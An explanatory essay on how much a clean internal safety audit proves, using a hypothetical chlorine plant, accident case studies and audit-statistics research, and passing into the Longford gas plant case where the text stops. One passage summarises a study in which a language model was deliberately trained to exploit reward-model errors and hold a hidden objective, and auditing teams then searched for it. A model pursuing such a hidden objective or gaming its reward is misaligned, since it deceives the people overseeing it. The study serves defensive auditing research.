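# How far internal safety audits can be trusted in hazardous industries and AI labs

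## What a safety audit is and who relies on it

A safety audit is a systematic check of an organisation's safety arrangements against stated criteria, ending in a written report. Refineries, chemical plants, mines, airlines and nuclear operators have run such audits for decades, mostly with their own staff, and some researchers now propose the same for the companies that build the most capable AI models. Board directors, regulators with few inspectors, insurers, customers and people living near a plant rely on the results and usually cannot check for themselves. When an audit reports no serious problem (a clean audit), they have to decide how much reassurance to take from it.

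Directors may also have a legal reason to want a safety audit. Australia's model Work Health and Safety Act obliges a company's officers to take reasonable steps to verify that safety resources and processes exist and that people use them. *Issues in the Assurance and Verification of Work Health and Safety Information* (Martinov-Bennie, O'Neill and colleagues, 2014) explains that an officer who relies on a manager's expertise must also check that expertise. An audit is the obvious way to do that checking.

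A hypothetical plant unloads liquid chlorine from rail cars through a hose. Chlorine turns into a toxic gas when it escapes, so if the hose bursts, a gas detector should trigger a shut-off valve. If the valve stays open, a cloud of chlorine drifts over the town. That would be a major accident, meaning a rare event that causes many deaths or very large damage, unlike the everyday injuries of industrial work.

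### Why a quiet record proves so little

Suppose the hose bursts about once in fifty years, and a valve in good order fails to close on one burst in a hundred. A major release would then happen about once in 5,000 years with a good valve, and once in fifty with a valve that has rusted open. The chance of ten years without a release is 99.8% with the good valve and about 82% with the rusted one. A manager who initially put the chance that the valve was stuck all along at 20% should still put it at about 17% after ten years without a release. These numbers are invented, but for any sufficiently rare accident, a decade without one is likely whether or not the control works.

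Researchers run into the same problem with real data. Elliott et al. (2007) describe a safety management survey whose scores at 12 facilities correlated closely with three-year average injury rates. But they found it very difficult to gain comparable knowledge about the causes of major process accidents, because so few happen.

Injury rates give managers far more data, but mostly about other hazards. The sociologist Hopkins (2009) points out that most injuries and deaths at work come from hazards such as falls, crushings, electrocutions and vehicle accidents, so the statistics reflect how well a company manages those. Esso's gas plant at Longford in Australia, which exploded in 1998, had an impeccable lost-time injury rate. After the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, an independent panel found that BP had measured process safety at its US refineries mainly by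 injury rates, which had significantly hindered its view of the risk. AIChE (2014), the American chemical engineers' institute, still used the finding as a lesson. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, traces the same confusion to the aftermath of accidents at Grangemouth in 2000 and Texas City.

HPOG's *Occupational safety vs. process safety* describes the popular picture behind the confusion as an iceberg, with a few serious accidents and a great many minor ones beneath each major accident. On this view, a company that cuts the minor accidents should have fewer disasters. This works only where small and large accidents share causes. A rusted shut-off valve at the chlorine plant doesn't cause sprained ankles, so preventing sprains wouldn't reduce the danger from the valve.

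Occupational Health & Safety's *What the CSB Got Wrong* (2012) takes a contrary view. Responding to a US Chemical Safety Board hearing, it argues that personal and process safety are integrally related, that companies would run more risk if they lost their focus on personal safety, and that no single indicator can predict every catastrophe. The warning against neglecting falls and burns seems right, but it is not evidence that a low injury rate reveals anything about a valve's condition. The point about indicators strengthens the case for auditing, because if no single indicator is enough, someone has to inspect the controls.

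### Controls, criteria and findings

A control is a device, procedure or human action that prevents a major accident or limits its harm. The chlorine plant's controls include hose checks, the gas detector, the valve, a siren and an operator who stands by during unloading. A critical control, such as the valve, is one whose failure would leave a major accident likely or unchecked. The safety management system is the set of policies, procedures, roles and records through which the company manages its hazards. For the valve, it includes a written instruction to test it every six months, a technician assigned to do the test, a log, and a manager who reads the log.

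The Australian and New Zealand standard AS/NZS 4801, quoted by Martinov-Bennie and colleagues, requires auditors to determine whether the work conforms to the plan, whether the company carries out the plan effectively, and whether the plan suits the company's objectives. To check conformity at the plant, an auditor might establish that technicians signed for every six-monthly test, though the signatures could all be there even if the test were useless. The auditor might then watch a test to see whether the technicians really make the valve close, and ask an engineer whether closing it on an empty pipe shows that it would close against a full flow of chlorine.

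A finding is a recorded departure from the audit's criteria, such as two missed tests. The criteria therefore limit what an auditor can find. If they require only a signed log, a stuck valve with a signed log produces no finding. Van de Kerckhove, Groeneweg and colleagues (2011) complain in *Audits, Inspections and Investigations* that many audit systems check only whether a procedure exists. In their example of a fire instruction, workers also have to know the instruction, understand the reasons for it, want to follow it and be able to act when the fire gets out of hand.

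The word "audit" also covers quite different jobs. Martinov-Bennie and colleagues cite the safety researcher Ian Glendon's list of six types, which includes audits of one topic, such as hazardous substances, technical reviews of a plant or site, and audits of management as a whole. For anyone reading an audit result, the useful distinction in the list is between verification, which tests whether practice follows the company's procedures, and validation, which examines whether the management system is well designed.

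### Audits and their neighbours

Several other activities look like audits and often feed them.

| Activity | What people do at the chlorine plant | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection or test | A technician triggers the detector and times the valve | The condition of one device on one day |
| Risk assessment | Engineers work through what could burst or leak, and what would stop it | Which hazards exist and which controls they need |
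| Accident investigation | After a leak, a team reconstructs how it happened | The causes of one event |
| Safety audit | Auditors check whether the tests, assessments and investigations take place and work | Where the arrangements depart from the criteria |

An auditor may well trigger the valve as well. The purpose is then to find out whether the plant's own test records deserve belief.

An AI model evaluation tests what a model can do, or tends to do, under set conditions, for example whether it can break into a computer network. The closest equivalent for the chlorine plant is a laboratory measurement of chlorine's toxicity. That measurement matters a great deal for deciding which controls to install, but it doesn't show the state of the valve. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) includes models in an audit's scope,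 since auditors can examine whether the evaluations reflect the model's real behaviour. It separates that work from audits of the surrounding systems (access controls, monitoring, incident response) and of governance (who can stop a release, and who can override the decision).

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, classify safety work differently, by what it achieves. "Ensurance" makes a system safer, as when the plant fits a second valve of a different design. "Assessment" improves knowledge of how safe the system is, as when engineers estimate how often both valves would stick at the same time. "Assurance" demonstrates safety, often to people who took no part in the other work. One activity can do more than one of these, and an internal audit nearly always aims to do both assessment and assurance. Rae and Alexander note that regulators typically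 assume an activity that demonstrates safety would also have revealed danger. When that assumption is wrong, the activity can make people more confident than its findings about real problems justify, which Rae and Alexander call probative blindness.

### Who audits whom

In a first-party, or internal, audit, a company checks itself, using its own staff or consultants who take its instructions. In a second-party audit, someone with a commercial stake does the checking. For example, a chlorine supplier might send engineers to inspect a plant before agreeing to deliver, and the plant might audit the contractor who maintains its valves. A third-party audit comes from a separate body, often one that issues certificates, but the company under audit may well pay the fee, which raises questions of independence. External verification is checking by people the organisation neither employs nor directs.

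Martinov-Bennie and colleagues write that external audits are often more rigorous and closer to widely accepted standards, while internal auditors have more freedom to fit their criteria and methods to the company's purpose. That freedom could improve an audit or weaken it, because internal auditors can spend a week on a valve that no general standard mentions or leave that valve out of the audit.

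Companies usually divide responsibility according to the three lines model, promoted by the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body. The first line is the operating managers, who are responsible for the risk and run the controls. At the plant, they make sure that the valve test happens. The second line is the risk specialists, who set the test interval, advise the managers and challenge results that look wrong. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of both and reports to the board. According to Gomez and colleagues, reporting directly to the board supports the auditors' independence.

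In practice, a corporate safety department often carries out what the company calls the internal safety audit. Under the three lines model, that department belongs with the risk specialists, who may have helped design the arrangements they are checking. A director who receives a clean report should find out which group wrote it.

### An import from finance

Safety auditors took much of their method from the audit of company accounts. Auditors in both fields define a scope and criteria, choose a method, carry out the work and report. Financial auditors also have standard terms for how much confidence a report should give. In Australia, they distinguish "reasonable assurance", which ends in a positive conclusion about the accounts, from "limited assurance", where the auditor accepts more risk of error and gives only a negative conclusion, in effect that nothing came to light to suggest a problem.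 Martinov-Bennie and colleagues found no comparable standardisation in safety audits, so a report of "no serious findings" may be based on three weeks in the plant or an afternoon reading documents.

They also suggest that more error might be acceptable in safety audits than in financial audits, and that safety auditors might need a different degree of independence, because a poor safety outcome does not destroy an organisation overnight as a financial collapse can. This is plausible where the risk is sprains and cuts, but much less so at a plant that could release chlorine over a town.

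*The Audit Society* (1997), by Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, is the best-known account of how auditing spread beyond finance. It mainly covers Britain in the 1980s and 1990s, when auditing expanded into fields such as medicine and higher education. Auditors cannot easily judge the quality of a surgical operation or a lecture, so they examine the organisation's system for controlling quality instead. Organisations respond by reshaping themselves to be auditable, with systems that produce the records auditors look for.

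Power thought this could go wrong in two ways. Under "decoupling", a specialist office produces paperwork for the auditors while the real work carries on much as before. Under "colonisation", the audit's values and measures take over the work itself. Decoupling would occur at the chlorine plant if its safety office produced perfect test certificates for a valve that nobody had moved in years, and colonisation if its technicians came to regard producing the certificate as their job. Blewett and O'Keeffe, quoted by Martinov-Bennie and colleagues, similarly warn that attention in workplace safety can shift from improving safety to passing the audit.

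Power's thesis is an interpretation of a broad social change, not an estimate of how often audits fail. It also doesn't imply that records are worthless, since a plant that kept no record of its valve tests would be harder to manage and check.

### The American rule for chemical plants

A legal duty to audit may demand little. One US example is the process safety management rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, which applies to workplaces that handle dangerous chemicals above set quantities, such as 1,500 pounds for chlorine. Paragraph (o) of the text in force on 13 August 2026 covers audits (eCFR, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*). At least every three years, employers must certify that they have evaluated their compliance, to verify that their procedures and practices are adequate and that people follow them. At least one person "knowledgeable in the process" must conduct the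 audit. Employers must also produce a report, promptly decide on and document a response to each finding, document that they have corrected deficiencies, and keep the two most recent reports.

Paragraph (o) does not require auditors to be independent, so the engineer who runs the chlorine unit, and therefore knows the process, can audit it alone. The paragraph also doesn't set a minimum sample or require interviews. Appendix C gives much better advice. It recommends a leader who is impartial towards the area under audit, a field inspection, interviews with staff at all levels, and a sample large enough to give some confidence in the result. But by its own terms, the appendix adds nothing to the employer's obligations.

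Other paragraphs of the rule set timetables for related safety work. A team must update the hazard analysis at least every five years. Equipment tests follow a schedule based on manufacturers' recommendations and good engineering practice. An investigation must begin within 48 hours of an incident that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release. Employers must keep hazard analyses for the life of the process, but a plant that audits every three years may discard an audit report after about six. The rule is stricter about access. Employers must give auditors the information they need even if it is a trade secret, though they may require a confidentiality agreement.

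A parallel rule from the Environmental Protection Agency would go further by requiring third-party audits in some circumstances from 10 May 2027, according to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*. But National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026) reports that the agency proposed in February 2026 to rescind or narrow that requirement.

### The same terms at an AI lab

Most of these terms also apply to a company that develops frontier (the most capable) AI models. Its safety framework is a published set of rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards. For example, a lab might commit to stronger protections once a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The safeguards are the company's controls, and they include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), and limits on who can access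 the model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run a copy).

Labs also build test environments, computer systems in which staff evaluate a model's abilities by letting it attempt tasks, some of them hazardous. When the task is hacking, the barrier between the test environment and the internet is itself a control, and arguably a critical one. In a risk report, a lab describes the dangers it sees in its models and explains why it thinks its safeguards are adequate. In Rae and Alexander's terms, the safeguards are ensurance, the evaluations are assessment, and a risk report for outside readers is largely assurance.

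Gomez and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025 and found that labs were commissioning outside evaluations of particular capabilities and obtaining security certificates. The researchers saw little evidence that any assurance covered company-wide governance or a lab's compliance with its own safety framework. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for the companies that sign it to assign responsibility for assessing how they manage the gravest risks. The companies can decide who does the assessing, but the results should go to the board or its equivalent.

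How often to audit is harder to decide for an AI lab than for a chemical plant. Gomez and colleagues cite an interval of roughly 110 days between major model releases. If a lab releasing models at that pace were audited every three years, as the American chemical rule requires of plants, about ten releases would fall between audits.

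## Working out what a clean audit is worth

Auditing a company more often helps only if the auditors would report a serious weakness when there is one. The probability that they would is the audit's detection rate. Anyone judging a clean audit needs to estimate both this rate and how likely a serious weakness was before the audit.

If 200 of 1,000 plants like the chlorine plant have a serious weakness, such as a shut-off valve that has rusted open, the chance that a given plant has one is 20% before any audit. Auditors who visit every plant and detect 80% of the weaknesses would report 160 and miss 40. If they never raise a false alarm, the 800 sound plants would also get clean reports, so 40 of the 840 clean reports, or 4.8%, would go to plants with a serious weakness. Auditors who detect 30% would miss 140, so 14.9% of the 940 clean reports would go to plants with a serious weakness.

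The general formula follows the same steps. If p is the probability of a serious weakness before the audit and d is the detection rate, the probability that remains after a clean audit is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

The numerator is the share of plants that have a weakness and pass. The denominator is the share of all plants that pass.

The audit's assurance value is the drop from the first estimate to the second, which is about 15 percentage points for the better auditors and 5 for the worse ones. In the earlier example of the rusted valve, ten years without a release lowered the manager's estimate from 20% to about 17%. An audit that catches three weaknesses in ten is therefore only slightly more informative than ten years without a release.

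| Chance of a serious weakness before the audit | Left after a clean audit, d = 30% | d = 60% | d = 80% | d = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 14.9% | 9.1% | 4.8% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 41.2% | 28.6% | 16.7% | 4.8% |

The starting estimate is a matter of judgement. Unusually thorough inspections of similar plants are a good basis for it, and a director without them can try several values, as in the table. If a plant has a 50% chance of a serious weakness, an audit must catch 95% of such weaknesses for a clean result to bring the estimated risk down to 4.8%. For an average plant, an audit that catches 80% is enough to reach the same figure. A company can report a risk of 3.6% after a poor audit if the estimate was only 5% to begin with.

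False alarms make a clean audit slightly less reassuring, because a smaller share of clean reports then comes from sound plants. If auditors who catch 30% of unsound plants also reported a serious weakness at one sound plant in five, the chance that a plant with a clean report is unsound would be 17.9% instead of 14.9%. If auditors raised the alarm equally often at sound and unsound plants, that chance would stay at 20%, the same as before the audit, however many findings they wrote.

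The detection rate covers the whole audit, from planning to the last edit of the report. Suppose the auditors have a 70% chance of choosing the right equipment, an 80% chance of examining it in a way that would expose the fault, an 80% chance of recognising what they see, and a 90% chance of keeping it in the report as a serious finding. Multiplying these gives a detection rate of only 40%. A clean result would then lower the 20% estimate only to 13%.

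### Why a second clean audit adds so little

A manager who is unhappy with 14.9% might order a second audit. If each new audit had an independent 30% chance of catching what earlier audits missed, two clean results would lower the figure to 10.9%, and ten would lower it to less than 1%. But this calculation assumes that auditors miss things at random. An auditor who reads only the test log will miss a valve that closes on an empty pipe but jams against a full flow of chlorine, and so will next year's auditor if they read the same log.

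Suppose that the audit method cannot detect half of all serious weaknesses, and that auditors catch the rest 60% of the time. The overall detection rate is still 30%, so after one clean audit the chance of a serious weakness is still 14.9%. Of the 200 plants with a weakness, 100 will pass every time. Among the other 100, 40 pass the first audit and 16 also pass the second. That leaves 116 plants with a weakness among the 916 that have passed twice, or 12.7%. Repeated audits will eventually find all the detectable weaknesses, but the 100 plants with undetectable ones will remain among the 900 that pass, so no number of clean audits can take the estimate below 11.1%.

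A second audit is more informative if it uses a different method. If that method caught 60% of the weaknesses the first could not detect, and nothing else, two clean results would leave a 9.1% chance of a weakness. Repeating the original audit any number of times would leave a higher chance, even though the second method is no better overall than the first.

It is hard to establish how large such blind spots are in practice, but Robson, Macdonald and colleagues (2010) measured one kind in *Something might be missing from OHS audits*. They compared five audit methods used by public and non-profit organisations in Ontario with a recent Canadian standard for managing occupational health and safety, which they split into 163 pieces of content. On average, the methods covered 34% of the pieces fully and 40% partially, and omitted 26%. But they omitted 74% of the standard's content on internal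 audits, so an auditor following them would have asked little about whether the company's own audits worked.

An audit method that omits a quarter of a standard's requirements could miss more or less than a quarter of the dangerous weaknesses, because some requirements matter far more than others. The standard may also have gaps. But every auditor who uses the method will leave out the same things, so repeating the audit won't cover them.

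### Probative blindness in four accidents

The starting estimate and the detection rate are separate numbers in the formula, but in a real company confidence in safety can lower the detection rate, because people who are sure a plant is safe may look less hard. Rae and Alexander put strong prior belief first among seven conditions they think lead to probative blindness. They argue that a team expecting to find nothing tends to choose methods that confirm its belief, and to blame the test if a test goes badly.

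Rae and Alexander call this excess of confidence over knowledge probative blindness. They define it as a property of a particular activity, such as one week's audit, and not of a technique or a company. A director who lowers the estimate from 20% to 2% after a clean audit with a 30% detection rate has become more confident than the audit justifies.

To find examples, they went through official reports and supporting documents on four cases: the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, an Australian home insulation programme in which four people died in 2009 and 2010, the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010, and the Boeing 787 battery failures of 2013. They listed the safety activities in each case. To rule out other explanations, they set aside activities that never took place, that nobody had expected to reveal a problem, or that had no link to the accident. They also set aside those that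 had made people aware of the danger without leading to an effective response. The remaining activities were expected to be informative but had not changed what the decision-makers believed.

The 787 case most clearly illustrates a shared blind spot. GS Yuasa, a Japanese manufacturer, made the aircraft's lithium-ion batteries. In November 2006 its engineers drove a steel nail through one cell to cause a short circuit, and concluded from this single documented test that a short circuit in one cell would not spread to the others or start a fire. They had used a development unit instead of the final design, had not tested at the battery's maximum operating temperature, and had not fully reproduced how it would be installed in the aircraft. But GS Yuasa had more than 14,000 similar cells in service, and none had ever overheated uncontrollably.

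Thales, which designed the system containing the batteries, then used GS Yuasa's figures in its risk analysis, and Boeing used Thales's analysis in its own safety assessment. Engineers at the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, reviewed Boeing's assessment knowing that three companies had already found the battery safe. In January 2013 a battery caught fire in a parked Japan Air Lines 787 at Boston, and nine days later another failed in flight and forced an All Nippon Airways crew to make an emergency landing. In both cases, a short circuit in one cell had spread to its neighbours. The fleet had flown only about 52,000 hours. The battery had passed four sets of checks, but all four relied heavily on the same nail test to judge whether a fire could spread.

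GS Yuasa also put every battery through a CT scanner to look for manufacturing defects, and rejected fewer than 1% after its inspections. American investigators later found that the scanner's resolution settings were too coarse to show the debris and wrinkles the inspectors were looking for. The scan had almost no chance of detecting those defects, and repeating it would not have helped.

On Deepwater Horizon, the crew did get bad results. They lowered the pressure in the drill pipe to see whether the cement barrier would hold back the oil and gas, and the pressure rose again, which should have counted as a failure. The crew attributed the rise to a "bladder effect" in the surrounding pipe, ran a revised test on a different line and accepted that one. Rae and Alexander call this repetition "double dipping". It can make a good test much less reliable. If a test catches a leaking well 80% of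 the time and a crew will run it up to three times until it passes, the chance of catching the leak falls to 51%, because one mistaken pass is enough for the crew to accept the well.

In the Australian case, the government was paying for insulation in private homes, and until October 2009 its auditors inspected fewer than 1% of the installations. They prioritized checking paperwork because their main concern was fraud. A clean audit was therefore some evidence that the claims were honest, but no evidence about whether installers were fixing foil insulation with metal staples, a practice that electrocuted two of them.

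Rae and Alexander acknowledge that these cases are seriously limited as evidence. They chose accidents that investigators had already explained partly by false beliefs about safety, and they accepted the causal claims in the official reports. They also had to assume that people had acted reasonably on what they believed, since a manager who knowingly ran a risk can leave the same record as one who was honestly mistaken. Witnesses are little help, because their memory of what they believed changes after a disaster. The four cases establish that probative blindness happens, but they can't provide a detection rate, because the method can't count the ordinary checks that found a fault and prevented an accident.

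An unchanged belief is not enough to condemn an audit either, since a good audit of a sound plant would also leave everyone believing that the plant was sound. Rae and Alexander suggest studying normal operation instead, and asking how often safety activities lead to significant changes. Under the formula's assumptions, a company can run a rough version of this test on its own records. If there are no false alarms, the share of audits that report a serious weakness should equal p multiplied by d. If only two audits in a hundred report one, and the safety director thinks that 20% of sites have one, then the detection rate is about 10%. A clean audit from that programme lowers the estimate for a site only from 20% to 18.4%. The director can reject this conclusion only by arguing that far fewer than 20% of sites have serious weaknesses, and will need some evidence for that besides the clean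 audits.

### Do auditors agree with each other?

Direct measurements of detection rates are very hard to find. Researchers have more often studied whether two auditors reach the same result, but there are few of those studies too. Robson and colleagues describe a search of six databases that found information on only 17 audit methods, and report that consistency can be low even among experienced auditors.

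*Occupational Health and Safety Management Audit Instruments* (Bigelow and Robson, 2005) describes one set of tests by the Finnish researcher Kuusisto. He used a 29-item audit in which the auditor rates each safety activity on a four-step scale from poor to excellent, and compared his ratings with those of company evaluators at six American workplaces. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), ranged from −0.03 to 0.46. At three Finnish companies, where the other raters were his own safety students, agreement was higher but still varied from 0.36 to 0.83.

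Kuusisto then wrote a new audit method to improve consistency. In a trial of the revised version at one company, his ratings were closest to those of the managing director, who was also the safety manager, and furthest from those of the employees' safety representative. One trial proves little, but an internal auditor might treat a safety representative's disagreement as a reason to investigate further.

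When two auditors disagree about the same valve, at least one is wrong, so poor agreement suggests a low detection rate. Good agreement is less informative than it looks, because two auditors who read the log and never test the valve will agree perfectly and both miss the fault.

### Do better audit scores go with fewer accidents?

If audits detect real weaknesses, sites with good results should have fewer accidents. South African mining in the 1980s was an early test. Many mines had joined a scheme that awarded up to five stars for safety management, and injury rates were falling fast. Eisner and Leger (1988), in *Safety in South African mines*, pointed out that death rates in underground gold and coal mines had stayed level over the same decade. They found no evidence that better safety explained the fall in injuries. Replying for the mining industry in *Discussion*, Wagner (1988) objected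 that their paper portrayed the industry as having little concern for its workers.

In a companion paper, Eisner and Leger compared the stars directly with accident rates at 33 sites, and Bigelow and Robson report the correlations. If the stars were informative, sites with more stars should have had lower accident rates, so the correlations should have been clearly negative. For deaths, the correlation was −0.14 in 1985 and −0.23 in 1986. For reportable injuries, it was 0.07 and 0.02, slightly in the wrong direction. None of the four correlations was statistically significant.

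This is weaker evidence against the star ratings than it may seem. With 33 sites, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.34 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The ratings also varied little, since by 1986 58% of the mines had five stars and another 27% had four. But having so many top ratings was itself a problem. Five stars required at least 90% in every part of the audit, which Eisner and Leger considered close to perfection for a mine, yet several five-star mines regularly had several deaths a year. The researchers strongly suspected that the auditing was biased but could not prove it.

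The audit's design may have contributed. According to Bigelow and Robson, it missed major mining hazards while covering minor ones in detail. Mines could earn 260 points for setting standards and having procedures to maintain them, but only 40 for following the rules, as observed by the auditors.

Later evidence from South Africa is more favourable. Hedlund (2014), in *The relationship between the implementation of voluntary Five-Star occupational health and safety*, studied manufacturers in a similar star system run by NOSA, in which the elite NOSCAR award ranks above five stars. He wrote to all 399 manufacturers that NOSA had rated between 1997 and 1999 and received 234 usable replies. He then compared the deaths and permanently disabling injuries they reported with the number expected at the national manufacturing rate.

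| Rating | Deaths reported | Deaths expected | Disabling injuries reported | Disabling injuries expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 stars | 5 | 5.4 | 26 | 47 |
| 4 stars | 15 | 12.8 | 28 | 136 |
| 5 stars | 9 | 13.5 | 45 | 176 |
| NOSCAR | 0 | 5.9 | 8 | 59.7 |
| All | 29 | 37.6 | 107 | 419 |

Hedlund concludes that the stars are a sound though imperfect predictor of injury rates. The companies reported only about a quarter of the expected number of disabling injuries. The evidence on deaths is much weaker. A company needed a record free of deaths to compete for the NOSCAR award, so the zero in the NOSCAR row partly reflects that requirement. The other companies reported 29 deaths, close to the expected 31.7.

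A similar circularity affects the ordinary stars. NOSA awarded them partly for management effort and partly for a low rate of injuries that cost working time. Five stars required no more than one such injury per 200,000 hours worked. Stars would therefore be somewhat related to serious injuries even if the auditors' inspection of the management system had no value. Hedlund also had no control group, relied on companies' self-reports, and got fewer replies from companies with low ratings.

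He also found signs of concealment. Auditors looked at the previous 365 days, and one company's safety officer hid the deaths of two contractors from them by letting the rating lapse until the deaths were too old to count. In the survey, 72% of respondents disagreed that they could hide a sensitive safety issue from an auditor. Companies that thought they could hide one tended to have poorer attitudes to safety, but their star ratings were not measurably lower. If the auditors had been good at detecting poor safety management, those companies should have had fewer stars.

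According to Hedlund, Robson and Bigelow reviewed the field in 2010 and found only one study, Eisner and Leger's comparison of 33 sites, that had tested statistically whether an audit's results matched other signs of good safety management. Most audit users are therefore relying on methods that nobody has tested in this way.

Even a strong correlation between audit results and injuries would not show that audits predict toxic releases at a plant that handles chlorine, because falls and crushed hands have different causes from a release. A public inquiry into South African mining, which Hedlund cites, reported that safety rating systems had lost much of their credibility because major disasters kept happening at highly rated mines. This evidence is anecdotal, but it concerns disasters rather than everyday injuries.

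Audits can also do good without detecting much. In *Understanding how and why audits work in improving the quality of hospital care*, Hut-Mossel, Ahaus and colleagues (2021) reviewed 85 papers and concluded that audits imposed from outside make staff more aware of quality, though the improvement levels off over time. A group of practitioners they consulted said this happens after about three years. Similarly, technicians at the chlorine plant might free a sticking valve because they know an audit is coming. That would make the plant safer and the audit worthwhile, but the detection rate would still limit how informative the clean report is.

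### Planting faults to measure detection

A company can estimate its detection rate by sending two teams to audit the same sites separately. Suppose the first team reports ten serious weaknesses and the second reports eight, with four on both lists. The second team found four of the first team's ten, so its detection rate is roughly 40%. If it also found 40% of all the weaknesses, the total is about 20. The teams found 14 between them, so about six remain. This only works if the teams search independently and no weakness is much harder to find than the rest. The calculation leaves out weaknesses that neither team could find, so the estimated detection rate will usually be too high.

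Planting faults avoids part of this problem, because someone knows the right answer in advance. The faults should not create real danger, as jamming a working valve on a live chlorine line would. A manager could instead add a run of suspiciously identical valve closing times to a copy of the test log, fit a dead gas detector to a line that is shut down and empty, or ask an operator to describe the emergency procedure wrongly. A person outside the audit team keeps the list of planted faults, compares it with the audit report and makes sure that every fault is removed afterwards. The comparison also exposes faults that auditors noticed but left out of the report.

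If auditors report 12 of 20 planted faults, their estimated detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 81%. If a plant has a 20% chance of a serious weakness, a clean audit would lower that chance to between 4.5% and 13.8%. This range is wide, but it is based on a measured detection rate, which most audit reports don't include.

Marks and colleagues (2025), a group based largely at the AI developer Anthropic, ran a planted-fault test on a language model in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. AI developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second program that scores its answers. The researchers taught their model about a set of supposed errors in reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. They checked that it also exploited errors it had learned about but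 had never been rewarded for exploiting. The model now had a hidden objective known to the researchers, which was to give answers that reward models would score highly, according to what it had been taught.

Four teams who knew nothing about this objective or the training then investigated the model. Three of them had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three identified the objective. They searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing answers, and used interpretability tools, which analyse the calculations inside a model. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it did not find the objective.

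Four attempts are too few to give a useful detection rate, and all four teams examined the same model with the same hidden objective. The only team with restricted access was the one that failed, which suggests that access matters, but the failure could also reflect that team's skill or luck. The test does show that auditors can find a hidden objective of this kind, which no number of clean audits of ordinary models could have shown.

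A planted-fault test can include only faults that the people choosing them can imagine. If those people share the auditors' assumptions, the test will overstate how often auditors find the weaknesses that matter most. Copying faults from real accidents helps, as does having people from another site or company choose them. A team that has joined an auditing game expects to find something, while internal auditors at a plant with a good record usually don't. A company that wants to know how its routine audits perform should therefore plant the faults during a routine audit, without telling the auditors which one.

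## Setting the scope: critical controls or the paperwork about them

An audit's scope limits its detection rate before anyone visits the site, because even perfect auditors will miss a weakness that lies outside it.

A company can set an audit's scope by identifying the accidents it most needs to prevent and the controls that should stop them. It can also start from its safety management system and check that each part is in place. Auditors using these two approaches can reach opposite conclusions about the same plant.

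### Starting from the accident

At the chlorine plant, the first step is to name the major accidents that could happen, such as a burst unloading hose or an overfilled storage tank. Each should be named specifically enough that an engineer could describe how it would unfold. "Loss of containment" is too vague, because it could mean anything from a dripping joint to a toxic cloud and gives an auditor no particular equipment to check.

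The next step is to list the controls for each accident and pick out the critical ones. One way is to suppose that a control has failed and ask what would still stop the accident. If the hose checks lapse and a hose bursts, the detector and the shut-off valve can still stop the flow. If the valve jams, nothing else at the plant can stop the flow, so the valve is critical. The detector is critical too, because it triggers the valve. The operator on standby can also trigger the valve with an emergency button, but may not be able to reach the button in a cloud of chlorine.

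The plant then has to state what each critical control must do in a real accident, specifically enough that a test could prove the claim false. For example, it could state that a valve "closes fully within 15 seconds against a full flow of chlorine", rather than just that the valve "works".

Finally, the auditors write down, before they visit, what evidence would show that the control is failing. If the Deepwater Horizon crew had agreed beforehand that a rise in pressure meant failure, they would have found it harder to explain away the bad reading.

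| Control | What it must do | Evidence that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Gas detector | Signal the valve within 10 seconds of chlorine reaching it | No signal when a technician releases test gas at the sensor |
| Shut-off valve | Close fully within 15 seconds against full flow | Slow or partial closure in a realistic test |
| Standby operator | Stay near the emergency button throughout a delivery and press it at the first sign of a leak | An empty post during a delivery, or an operator who doesn't know when to press the button |

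These figures are invented. A real plant would calculate them from how fast chlorine would escape and how far away the nearest houses are. The auditors may also find no evidence either way, perhaps because technicians have only ever tested the valve on an empty pipe. That should count as a finding, since the plant is relying on something nobody has checked.

When a control is failing, auditors should ask why, and the cause is often in the management system. If a valve has rusted because the maintenance team lost two technicians, other valves have probably missed their maintenance too.

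### Checking the management system part by part

Auditors can instead divide the safety management system into parts, such as training, risk assessment, maintenance and incident investigation. For each part, they look for a written procedure, a responsible manager and recent records.

This approach lets head office ask the same questions at every site and compare the answers. Auditors can also find weaknesses that affect many controls at once. A team that spends its week on one hose and one valve might never notice that the plant has no procedure for assessing changes to its equipment.

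But a company can have every part in place and still not control its hazards. In *Is it time, in the process industry, to question the limits*, Le Coze and Dupré argue that these audits capture an organisation's formal structure but miss much of how it works in practice. Accident investigators, by contrast, uncover conflicts, time pressure and poor communication between departments or companies. Le Coze and Dupré recall French officials asking in 2004, after one such investigation, why nobody did this work before an accident. Part of the reason is surely that auditors have to examine the whole plant, whereas investigators already know which vessel broke. The auditors' job is more manageable if they work from a short list of major accidents.

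Le Coze and Dupré also cite a more favourable study, by Chaplin and Hale, of such a system at a petrochemical company. Chaplin and Hale were fairly positive about its value, but thought it would suit organisations used to paperwork better than those that constantly have to improvise. Even a company used to paperwork may well have to improvise in an emergency at a chemical plant.

Auditors also have less time for major accident hazards when the same audit covers other subjects. A team with a week to cover everything from ladders to waste water may have only an afternoon for the valve. In *The process safety audit*, Allford reports a survey of members of the European Process Safety Centre, all large multinationals. Two thirds audited process safety as part of a general audit of safety, health and the environment. This reduces the burden on each site, but Allford notes that it is hard to find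 auditors who know all the subjects well.

### The Longford gas plant

Esso Australia, a subsidiary of the American oil company Exxon, ran three gas plants at Longford in Victoria. Gas Plant 1, the oldest, had started up in 1969. It used a light oil to absorb heavier hydrocarbons, such as propane, from natural gas. The plant then heated the oil to drive the hydrocarbons out, and pumps sent the hot oil round again. On its way, the oil warmed several vessels that had cold liquid flowing through them.

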